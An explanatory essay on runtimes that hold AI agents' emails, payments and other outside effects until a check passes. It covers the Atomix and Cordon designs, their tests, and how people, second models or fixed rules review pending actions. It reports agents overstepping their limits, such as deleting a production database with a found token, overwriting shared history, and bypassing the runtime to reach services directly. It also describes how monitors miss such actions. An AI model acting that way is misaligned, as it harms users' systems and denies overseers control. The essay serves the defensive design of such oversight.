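A 48-hour grace period expires even if no one has read the notice. Some recent software for AI agents instead ends the wait when a condition is met. This software, called a runtime, handles the agent's tool calls. It lets the agent read and edit files as usual but holds back emails, payments and other outside effects until the agent has finished a piece of work and that work has passed a check. If the check fails, the runtime discards the held actions.

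Gray's rule that a database should defer real actions until commit works the same way. But a database transaction has a clear end and fixed rules about what is valid, whereas somebody has to decide when an agent's task is finished and what counts as valid.

### The output commit problem

Engineers met a similar problem in systems that have to survive crashes. A long-running program can save its state periodically and, after a crash, return to the last saved state, or checkpoint. Suppose a program saves a checkpoint at noon, at 12:05 sends a cash machine a message to pay out $100, and crashes at 12:06. It restarts from its noon state, which contains no record of the payment. If the message had gone to another program in the same system, that program could return to an earlier state too, but the system can't take back cash that a customer already has.

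In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe the output commit problem. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent the output, whatever fails later. It could save a checkpoint before every output, but that slows the program down if it produces output often. It could instead log every event it could not reproduce by itself, such as the messages it received and their order. After a crash, the program restores its last checkpoint and replays the log to arrive at the same output.

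*Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent from the 1980s, describes a version of this rule for programs that exchange messages. A message can leave the system once all the earlier messages that led to it are in permanent storage. The length of the wait depends on how long the logging takes. Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead of such methods by how long output waits and how much the system slows down.

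These methods protect against crashes but not against mistakes. If the program orders the wrong payment, the system still releases it once the log is complete. A runtime for agents has to hold output longer, since a later step may fail or a check may find that the action was wrong. Replay is also less dependable with an agent, because a language model may choose differently the second time. Unless the runtime has logged the model's earlier answers, an agent that restarts from a checkpoint could send a second email that contradicts the first.

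### Compensating one step at a time

Another approach is to let every step take effect and reverse the steps if something goes wrong. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed this for long database transactions, which hold on to the records they use and make shorter transactions wait. The paper splits a long transaction into a series of small ones, called a saga. Each one commits separately, and other work can run in between. The database guarantees that it will either finish all the steps or run compensating transactions for the completed ones.

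The trip that Gray's travel agent arranged would work well as a saga. If no rental car is available, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. But each step in a saga takes effect as soon as it runs, so every step needs a good compensation. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that developers have to write compensations for each application, that a compensation can fail, and that it may not restore the original state.

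*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies sagas to agents. It requires every action with an outside effect to come with a compensation, but notes that an email has none. Compensation is also harder when several agents work at once. If one agent books a hotel room and another then arranges a meeting at that hotel, cancelling the room to undo the first agent's work would spoil the second's.

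Designers also disagree about whether an agent's permission to take an action should include permission to reverse it. In the five-plane design, permission for an action includes permission for its compensation. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) does not compensate automatically, and any compensation needs its own authorisation. Shared permission allows a faster response to a failure, but separate authorisation seems safer when the compensation is something like a large refund.

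*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal for letting users undo the actions of language-model agents. The user lets the agent act, inspects the result and rolls it back if necessary, instead of approving each action beforehand. The proposed runtime provides an undo function and "damage confinement", which limits how much harm an action can do. Judging a result may be easier than predicting what a command will do, but a user who inspects an email only after the agent has sent it cannot stop it.

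Rollback is still rare in research on agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. While 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, only 27 offered a way to roll back decisions it had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the information was corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues describe the counts as estimates and not a census. They searched specifically for work on rollback, so its share of the whole field may be lower.

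### Atomix and the confirmation email

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine sagas with deferral. Their runtime, also called Atomix, compensates for actions that it can reverse and holds the others. In their main example, an agent books a holiday and then sends the customer a confirmation:

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car. Atomix passes these calls on at once, and the agent receives the companies' real confirmations.
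2. The agent calls a tool to send the confirmation email. Atomix stores the call and replies that the email is queued.
3. When every call has returned, the program that runs the agent closes the transaction. Atomix then accepts no further steps into it.
4. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish, commits the transaction and sends the email.

If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the reservations that succeeded and discards the email, so the customer never reads about the failed booking. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee. Like Gray's travel agent, the AI agent needs the companies' answers to continue planning, so Atomix makes the bookings immediately. It can hold the email because the rest of the plan doesn't depend on it.

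The "queued" reply lets the agent continue without waiting for the email to go out. It is more accurate than Gmail's premature "Message sent". An agent could still misread "queued" and tell the user that the customer has received the email, so Atomix also reports the outcome once the transaction commits or aborts.

### Effect classes

Whether Atomix holds an action depends on the action's effect class. A developer assigns the class in an adapter, a short piece of code that connects a tool to the runtime.

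| Class | Examples | When the action runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database changes, refundable bookings | At once | Atomix compensates for it |
| Bufferable | Writes to local files or memory | At commit | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Emails, money transfers, physical actions | At commit | Atomix discards it |

The last class corresponds to Gray's real actions. Atomix holds bufferable actions in the same way, although it could also reverse them afterwards. For example, when a file is changed, a developer can choose either to restore the old contents after an abort or to wait until commit to write the new ones.

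An optional fourth class covers actions on services that detect repeated requests, as some payment services do. Atomix runs these actions immediately and needs no specially written compensation for them. Duplicate detection prevents an agent from paying twice when a call times out and it tries again. But it does not return a payment that the agent should never have made, so a developer who wants protection from wrong payments should put payments in the irreversible class.

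Outsiders can see reversible actions before the check. A hotel, for example, receives a reservation and then a cancellation, and may turn away another guest in between. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this drawback so that Atomix can work with companies that have not changed their systems to suit it.

### When a transaction can commit

Atomix commits a transaction only after the transaction is closed, so that Atomix has a complete list of everything the agent read or changed in it. All earlier work on anything in that list must also have finished.

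Atomix numbers transactions from a counter to keep track of their order. Suppose transaction 8 changes a customer's booking while transaction 5 is still working on the same booking and transaction 6 is working on someone else's. Transaction 8 waits for transaction 5 but not for transaction 6. If transaction 5 then changes something that transaction 8 has already read, Atomix aborts transaction 8 and retries it with the new data, so the customer doesn't receive an email about a booking that another agent has just cancelled.

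In a simulation, Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents cancel and modify the same orders. Atomix prevented all conflicting changes in 100 runs. Locking an order only during each call led to about 4.9 conflicts per run, because another agent could change the order while the first was still planning. Locking everything until an agent finished its workflow also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

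The length of the wait depends mostly on how much work the developer puts in one transaction. If each tool call is a separate transaction, an email can go out almost immediately, before the agent takes its next step. If a whole day's work is one transaction, the morning's emails go out in the evening. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only the actions that have to succeed or fail together, which usually means one phase of the agent's work. A stuck agent can also delay other transactions until the program running that agent stops waiting for it.

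The runtime's own work takes almost no time by comparison. Atomix adds about 7.7 microseconds to a step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and ten seconds.

### A test with emails that should not go out

To test the hold on irreversible actions, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow that tried to send an email and then had to abort. The abort had one of five causes: a tool failed, a call timed out, another agent had changed the data, a check rejected the transaction, or the agent had tried several plans in parallel and chosen a different one. They ran each method 100 times per cause, so each had 500 chances to send an email that should not have gone out.

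| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only, as in a saga | 400 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel code for each tool | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback, with a hold added for email | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not score zero by blocking everything. Compensation failed because it starts after the email has been sent. Checkpoint and replay failed when a tool broke down or a call timed out, because the restored agent repeated the call and sent the email again.

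For each reason, a method sent either all 100 emails or none, so the 500 trials are closer to five yes-or-no results, and more trials would have added little. They show how each method handles five known situations but don't measure how often agents send emails they shouldn't. Mohammadi and colleagues also built their own versions of the rival methods for the test instead of using finished products.

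Two other methods did as well as Atomix because they also held the email until the end, but Atomix takes less work to set up. Its adapters need about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for the try-confirm-cancel method and 30 for the method with locks. This matters because developers may not write the code for every tool. In another test, the try-confirm-cancel method covered only the database, and it sent the emails from every plan the agent had rejected.

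Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks, making 30% of tool calls fail at random. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoint and replay, which is too close to show that Atomix works better for completing tasks. With the other methods, it completed at most two.

### Cordon's check of the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on actions that look harmless individually. For example, an agent investigating why a website is down might read logs that contain a password-like key for another service. It then summarises the logs, writes a note and prepares a message to the team on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is part of the job, but together they may send the key to everyone in the channel.

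Their runtime, Cordon, treats the whole task as one transaction. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. The agent sees its changes when it rereads the file, but the real file stays the same. Messages and other outside effects go into an outbox. Cordon also records where information came from, so it can link the Slack message to the summary and the summary to the log with the key, even though the agent may have paraphrased or encoded the key in the message.

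When the task ends, Cordon checks the files, the outbox and these links together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and a set of rules. For example, information derived from a secret must not go to an unauthorised destination, and untrusted text must not cause changes to sensitive settings. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox; otherwise, it discards both. Some actions also need a person's approval, which covers only a particular action and destination for a limited time.

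Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a risky action. In one, a routine-looking helper command added data to a settings file for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files in a folder where the agent was allowed to work. Cordon stopped the clean-up because the number of deletions exceeded a limit. A similar limit might have stopped Atlassian's script.

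Without protection, the agent completed the risky action in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped all 45 before the action took effect. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as sandboxes and filters for outgoing text, stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26.

The comparison favours Cordon in several ways. Chen and colleagues built the test set themselves, by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk that Cordon's design addresses. The figure of 14 appears to be a total across the nine defences, each tested separately against the five risks, so it doesn't show how well several of them together would protect a company. A perfect score on this set is good evidence that the mechanism works as intended, but weak evidence that it would handle risks its designers didn't think of.

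All 45 workflows were risky, so they also could not measure how often Cordon would block something harmless. On samples from two standard sets of ordinary tasks, the agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% both times on the other. Cordon therefore probably doesn't block many necessary actions, but these scores don't measure how often it would ask a person to approve something harmless.

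### The cost of Cordon's check

The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request and 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected risky ones, because rejection made the agent stop early. Chen and colleagues also report that, excluding approval waits, tasks ran about a quarter faster than on the unprotected agent. That figure comes from the same 45 workflows, so it is not evidence that Cordon would speed up ordinary work.

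These times also depend on the approver answering quickly. The published averages imply that approval took about 12 seconds per workflow when the approver accepted everything. If the approver has gone home for the night, the action stays in the outbox until morning.

The shadow copies also make commands start more slowly in a large project, because Cordon copies the agent's working files into a temporary folder before running a command. To save time, it leaves out some folders that change often.

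Cordon undoes local changes quickly and thoroughly. Chen and colleagues tested it on five simulated failures, three times each. It discarded the changes in about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary reset command left a median of 73 differences behind because it does not remove new files that Git isn't tracking. Adding Git's clean-up command brought the success rate to 12 out of 15, but did not fix a case in which the agent had changed a file's permissions.

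### What a check can recognise

Holding an action is only useful if the check can tell good actions from bad ones. Atomix's commit rule ensures that the work is complete and up to date, but not that it makes sense. Developers can add their own check before commit. In a small test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid transactions without such a check and none when it was added.

An agent deleted PocketOS's database with a `volumeDelete` command. If Atomix had held that command as an irreversible action, it would still have sent the command to Railway as soon as the agent's transaction was complete, because nothing had failed and no other agent was working on the volume. Stopping the deletion would have taken a rule such as "never delete a production volume", or a person reviewing the held actions.

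Cordon's built-in rules cover secrets, permissions and unusually large changes. An email to the wrong Larry contains nothing secret and goes to a valid address, so Cordon would probably release it. The user might notice the wrong name, since the outbox holds all the agent's outgoing messages together at the end of the task.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) describes a newer system that uses the model itself for part of the check. Its data analysis agent explores the data, then writes and runs code, and keeps the results only if they pass validation. If the code produces an error, the system tries again. It also compares the model's confidence in important parts of the code with and without the evidence from its exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may be a guess, so the system examines it.

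Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over leading agents on data-analysis benchmarks. These benchmarks measure the quality of answers rather than the number of harmful emails or payments prevented, so the result only indirectly supports using such a check on outside effects. A model that has misunderstood its instructions may also be confident in the wrong action, as Atlassian's engineers were in their list of IDs.

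### Actions outside the runtime

A runtime can hold only the calls that pass through it. Atomix needs an adapter for every tool, and an agent that reaches a service without using an adapter avoids the hold. Agents that use a shell can often do this, because a single command can contact a website directly.

Cordon closes part of this gap by running commands in a sandbox with no network access by default. It rejects tools it doesn't support, or records that an action took place outside its control. When a command needs the network, Cordon lets it contact only approved addresses and logs the traffic. These requests apparently go out while the command is running instead of waiting in the outbox, so the final check can report them but not take them back.

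A runtime would not have helped PocketOS if the agent could still have read the token it found and contacted Railway directly. It is safer to keep such credentials where only the runtime can use them, so that an agent that bypasses the runtime cannot log in.

### Wrong labels

The email test included a version of Atomix in which the email had the wrong class. It sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails, because Atomix had no reason to hold them. In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues introduced one kind of labelling error at a time and ran 200 trials of each:

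| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Action in the wrong class | 17 irreversible actions escaped |
| No compensation provided | 35 irreversible actions escaped, with an alert |
| Too few affected records listed | 66 conflicting changes |
| Too many affected records listed | No errors, but Atomix may wait unnecessarily |

A developer who is unsure what an action affects should list too much, because that is the only safe error. For the same reason, the developer should label an action of unknown class as irreversible. But an agent can't get a real answer from a held action, so labeling everything irreversible would leave the agent unable to do much.

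A change to a provider's service can also make a correct label wrong or a wrong label correct. Before Railway extended its 48-hour wait to the API, a developer who knew only about the dashboard could easily have labelled `volumeDelete` as reversible, and Atomix would then have run it immediately. The same label would have been correct after the change.

### Releasing two held actions

Suppose an agent refunds a customer by bank transfer and sends an email to say so. The runtime holds both until the task passes its check, then releases them. The email goes out, but the bank then rejects the transfer. The customer has been told about a refund that didn't happen, and the runtime can't recall the email.

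Atomix releases held actions one after another, so some can go out even if a later one fails. It retries a failed action a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went out and which did not. It appears to release actions in the order the agent requested them, so it is safer for the agent to request the transfer first, because a failed transfer then stops the email.

Releasing both together would require the bank and the mail server to support something like Gray's two-phase procedure, in which each first guarantees that it can carry out its action. Mail servers and most web services don't offer this guarantee. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that sagas and other runtimes have the same limitation, which only the services could remove.

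A crash can also leave it unclear whether a single held action has run. If the runtime crashes after sending an email but before recording that it did, it has no way to determine on restarting whether the email went out. Sending it again may produce a duplicate, but not sending it may mean that nobody receives it. Some services accept an identifier with each request, like the numbers on Gray's deferred instructions, and use it to discard duplicates. In Atomix's crash tests, which used a local database, no action ran twice, but any action that hadn't run before the crash was lost.

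Where a service can't recognise duplicates, the other two runtimes stop rather than risk repeating an action. *Agent libOS* does not repeat an action with an unknown outcome until it has enough evidence of what happened. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

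## Which outside effects can wait

Holding an agent's action is practical only if the task can tolerate the wait. An agent can write a thank-you note and carry on without knowing when it will be sent, but it can't continue a negotiation until the other side has received its offer. The table sorts common outside effects by how well they tolerate delay.

| Outside effect | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
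| One-way messages, such as order confirmations | Yes | The agent's next step doesn't need an answer |
| Scheduled posts | Yes | The release time is already in the future |
| Ordinary payments, such as invoices | Yes, until the due date | The amount stays the same |
| Bookings | At a cost | Someone else may take the room, or its price may rise |
| Trades at moving prices | At a cost | The price may be worse when the order goes out |
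| Live conversation | Mostly not | The other person is waiting for each reply |
| Steps that need the other side's reply | Mostly not | The agent can't continue without it |
| Requests that disclose data by being sent | Mostly not | The agent usually needs the response at once |

The same tool can belong in several rows. An email that confirms an order is a one-way message, while an email asking a supplier whether an item is in stock needs a reply. A developer who gives the email tool a single label, as in Atomix, treats both alike.

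A delay can also make a correct message wrong. Suppose an agent writes a payment reminder on Monday with a 48-hour hold, and the customer pays on Tuesday. The reminder then goes out on Wednesday to someone who owes nothing. The system should check that a held message is still true before releasing it.

Sellers can sometimes let buyers delay a purchase without the risk of losing the booking. The ticket company that used soft deletes let buyers claim a seat for five minutes during checkout. An agent can use such a claim to secure the seat at once and leave the purchase pending. If the seller doesn't offer claims, the agent can make a refundable booking, as in the Atomix example.

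Trades are harder to delay because the price can move during the window. If the price isn't fixed until the order goes out, the customer bears that risk. If the broker fixed the price at the start and let customers cancel for free, they could cancel whenever the price moved against them, much as speculators returned unprofitable domain names.

The last row includes ordinary web searches. If an agent puts a patient's name and illness in a search query, the search company gets both as soon as the query is sent. Holding the query would keep the information private, but the agent needs the results to continue. Any check therefore has to be quick enough to run before each request leaves. An upload that needs no response, such as filing a report, can wait like a one-way message.

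### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose an agent has to make 12 calls, each of which needs the result of the one before. Holding each call for 30 seconds adds six minutes to the task. Holding each for 48 hours, as Railway does with deletions, adds 24 days.

If the 12 calls don't depend on one another, the agent can request them all at once, and the holds add only 30 seconds or 48 hours in total. The extra time depends on the longest chain of dependent calls, not the total number of calls. Three separate chains of four calls would add two minutes or eight days.

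While a call is pending, an agent that needs its result can either wait or continue on a guess. For example, an agent might ask a supplier whether 40 chairs are in stock, assume that they are, and email the customer a delivery date. If the supplier then says no, the agent has to discard that email and everything else it based on the guess. Continuing on a guess is safe only if all of that work is still pending too.

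Guessing becomes less useful as the chain grows. In a chain of 12 calls, the agent would have to guess 11 results before making the last call. If each guess had an independent 90% chance of being right, all 11 would be right only about 31% of the time.

### The length of the queue

A long window also creates a long queue. An agent that sends 200 messages an hour under a 48-hour window has 9,600 messages pending at any time after the first 48 hours. Cutting the window to one hour would reduce that to 200.

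The reviewer's work is the same in both cases, because 200 messages still arrive every hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. If the agent works around the clock and the reviewer works eight hours a day, the reviewer has to get through 4,800 messages a day, or one every six seconds.

A longer window helps with a temporary backlog, such as one that builds up over lunch or overnight, but not with a permanent shortage of reviewers. Suppose reviewers work in shifts around the clock and take 30 seconds per message. They get through 120 an hour, so the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After three days it contains 5,760 messages, which would take 48 hours to clear. If they review messages in order, later ones start to reach the end of their window unread. From then on, they can check at most 60% of the messages in time. Doubling the window would only postpone this by three days.

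### When outsiders have already seen the result

If a mistake takes effect before anyone catches it, undoing it may contradict what people have already seen. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe a mail server that deals with this problem. Their system lets an administrator undo a mistake that has affected every user, such as a faulty spam filter that has been deleting good mail since Monday:

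1. The system rewinds the whole server to its state before the mistake.
2. The administrator repairs the filter.
3. The system replays what users and outside senders did in the meantime, including delivering, moving and deleting messages.

During the replay, the good mail gets through. But if the repaired filter is stricter in some respects, a message that someone has already read may disappear. Brown and Patterson call this an external inconsistency. They count only changes to things that someone has already seen, because other changes are the purpose of the repair.

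To find these inconsistencies, the system records what it showed each user and compares that record with what the replay produces. It ignores new messages and changes in message order. It responds if a message or folder the user saw is missing or different, or if a user's command that worked the first time now fails.

The system can ignore the inconsistency, repair it or explain it, depending on the case. If a message has disappeared or changed, the system usually puts an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a folder needed for a later step no longer exists, the system creates a substitute under "Lost&Found" and sends the later messages there.

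Users may also have made decisions based on what they saw. If someone deleted a message after reading it and the repair changes its text, they might want to keep the new version. So the system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide again. It does this only for actions that would destroy or overwrite something, so that a long chain of dependent actions doesn't leave the user with too much to sort out.

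Brown and Patterson also use a delay to prevent some inconsistencies, but they delay failure notices rather than successful deliveries. When the server rejects a message, the system immediately tells the sender that delivery failed and that it will try again. It holds the final failure notice, typically for four hours. If an administrator fixes the server in that time, the message arrives and the sender never receives a final notice. Once the final notice has gone out, the system refuses to deliver the message during a replay, because the sender may already have done something else, such as writing to another person.

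They apply the same reasoning to commands that report their result immediately. If a user tries to create a folder with an invalid name, sees an error and chooses another name, a later replay doesn't create the first folder, even if the repaired server would now accept its name.

An agent could use a provisional notice in a similar way. While a refund is pending, it could tell the customer that the company has received the request and will confirm the outcome by the next day. The customer gets a prompt reply, and cancelling the refund doesn't make the message false. But the notice is itself an outside effect, so it must not promise anything that the review might reverse.

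These methods work best when the people affected use the same server. Brown and Patterson's system could put explanations in its own users' mailboxes, but it couldn't retrieve mail from anyone else's, and they had no plans to try. They believed that users would accept changes that were explained, but had not yet tested the system with people. Microsoft's message recall caused confusion when it removed emails that people had read, which suggests that some explanation is necessary.

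Undoing also takes longer the later it starts. In tests with 10,000 simulated users, the rewind took nearly ten minutes. The replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic at peak load, so half an hour of mail took about 23 minutes to replay. New mail had to wait until both had finished.

### Who checks the pending actions

A person, a fixed rule or a second AI model can inspect pending actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes the best study directly comparing people and models. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with a check by another model, which can block an action before it runs.

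An outside company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode let through only six of the commands the testers refused, so adding human review would have raised the number blocked only to 943 (89.6%).

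The share of dangerous commands that people refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The result probably exaggerates people's carelessness. The testers worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and obviously dangerous commands are probably easier for a model to recognise than an email with the wrong recipient. However, ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests too, so many may not be reading closely. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, but the higher rejection rate suggests that they give a whole task more thought than a single command. A reviewer might therefore do better with all of a task's pending messages on one page than with a separate prompt for each.

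Second models do worse on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The same version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

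Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with much less favourable results. In 128 ambiguous situations in software operations, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many never reached the second model, because auto mode lets agents edit files within a project without a check. The test probably used an early version, and its situations were deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict the 89% for obvious dangers.

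The next table applies these rates to the agent that sends 200 messages an hour, assuming that two of those are harmful, or 48 a day. The tests mostly covered commands and code rather than messages, so the table only illustrates how much the miss rate matters.

| Reviewer and test | Share missed | Harmful messages sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Person, obvious dangers | 86.4% | 41 |
| Second model, obvious dangers | 11% | 5 |
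| Second model, real overreach | 17% | 8 |
| Second model, ambiguous situations | 81% | 39 |

A fixed rule is better for dangers that someone can define in advance. It can hold every payment above $1,000, or every email to more than 50 people, and it applies the same limit every time. But it can't detect an email that promises the wrong discount. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends considering fixed safeguards especially for higher-risk actions, and using models for dangers that are hard to define, such as harmful content.

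### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A second model can also filter what a person sees. The version of auto mode that Anthropic tested on the 52 actions uses a quick first pass to flag anything suspicious and a slower second pass to examine only the flagged actions. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

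False alarms matter less if the action is already pending and a person can release it. At 200 messages an hour with two harmful ones, the first pass would flag about 17 harmless messages and nearly two harmful ones. A reviewer who read only the flagged messages would have about three minutes for each, instead of 18 seconds, and roughly one in ten would be harmful, instead of one in a hundred. People might pay more attention under those conditions, but Anthropic's study of human reviewers didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared.

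A rejection is also more useful when it comes immediately. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns the reason at once and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If a reviewer rejects an email two days after the agent wrote it, the session may be over, and someone has to restart the work or handle the email themselves.

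### What agent products do before sending or paying

Agent products commonly ask for approval before an important action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an earlier web-browsing agent, describes sorting actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI required safeguards such as confirmation for financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events, and blocked stock trading altogether.

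Its successor, ChatGPT agent, works similarly. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain websites. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that, at launch in 2025, the agent asked before submitting forms or sending emails and refused to make financial transfers. Watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive, whereas Gmail's timer keeps running.

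A user who notices a mistake a second after agreeing to an action can undo it only if the mail service or shop provides a way. If the agent clicks "Send" in Gmail, the five-second "Undo" link presumably appears in the agent's browser, where the user may not be looking.

According to IMDA, the approval that Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy needs depends on the action. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and asks again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. This reduces the number of prompts, but a permanent permission also removes the user's chance to notice when an ordinary command is wrong on a particular day.

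Anthropic has moved further from asking users about each action. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most Claude apps on those plans. It still advises users to review important changes to production systems themselves.

### Official guidance

Official guidance still relies heavily on human approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly by six cyber security agencies, recommends that agents get a person's approval before any high-impact action. Its examples include resetting systems, deleting critical records and "network egress" (sending data out of the organisation's network). The agencies limit this last example to cases where an error would have serious consequences, because otherwise every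 web search would need approval. Someone still has to identify those cases before the agent sends the request.

The agencies also want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. OpenAI's Operator followed this only in part. OpenAI wrote the policy but relied at least partly on training the model to follow it, so the model had to recognise when an action needed confirmation. An approval step in the mail or payment system would apply even if the model failed to request it.

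The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends something close to an outbox for one action, the deletion of logs or audit records. If an agent asks to do this, the system should quarantine the request until a person has reviewed and approved it. The request has no timer, and the delay does little harm because organisations rarely need to delete logs urgently.

IMDA likewise recommends refusing an action by default if no approver can be reached. This is sensible for a large payment, but sending a customer no reply may be worse than sending an unapproved one.

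IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing only high-risk actions, giving reviewers a set time to decide, and passing the request to someone else if a reviewer is unavailable.

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject actions and how quickly they respond. Neither measure is conclusive. For example, a 3% rejection rate could mean that reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it, or that 97% of the actions were fine. An organisation could learn more by occasionally adding a simulated harmful action to the queue, as Anthropic's study did, and counting how many reviewers stop it.

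Reviewers can stop an action only if it reaches the queue. In tests during 2026, agents reached live outside systems through routes where nothing held their actions back.
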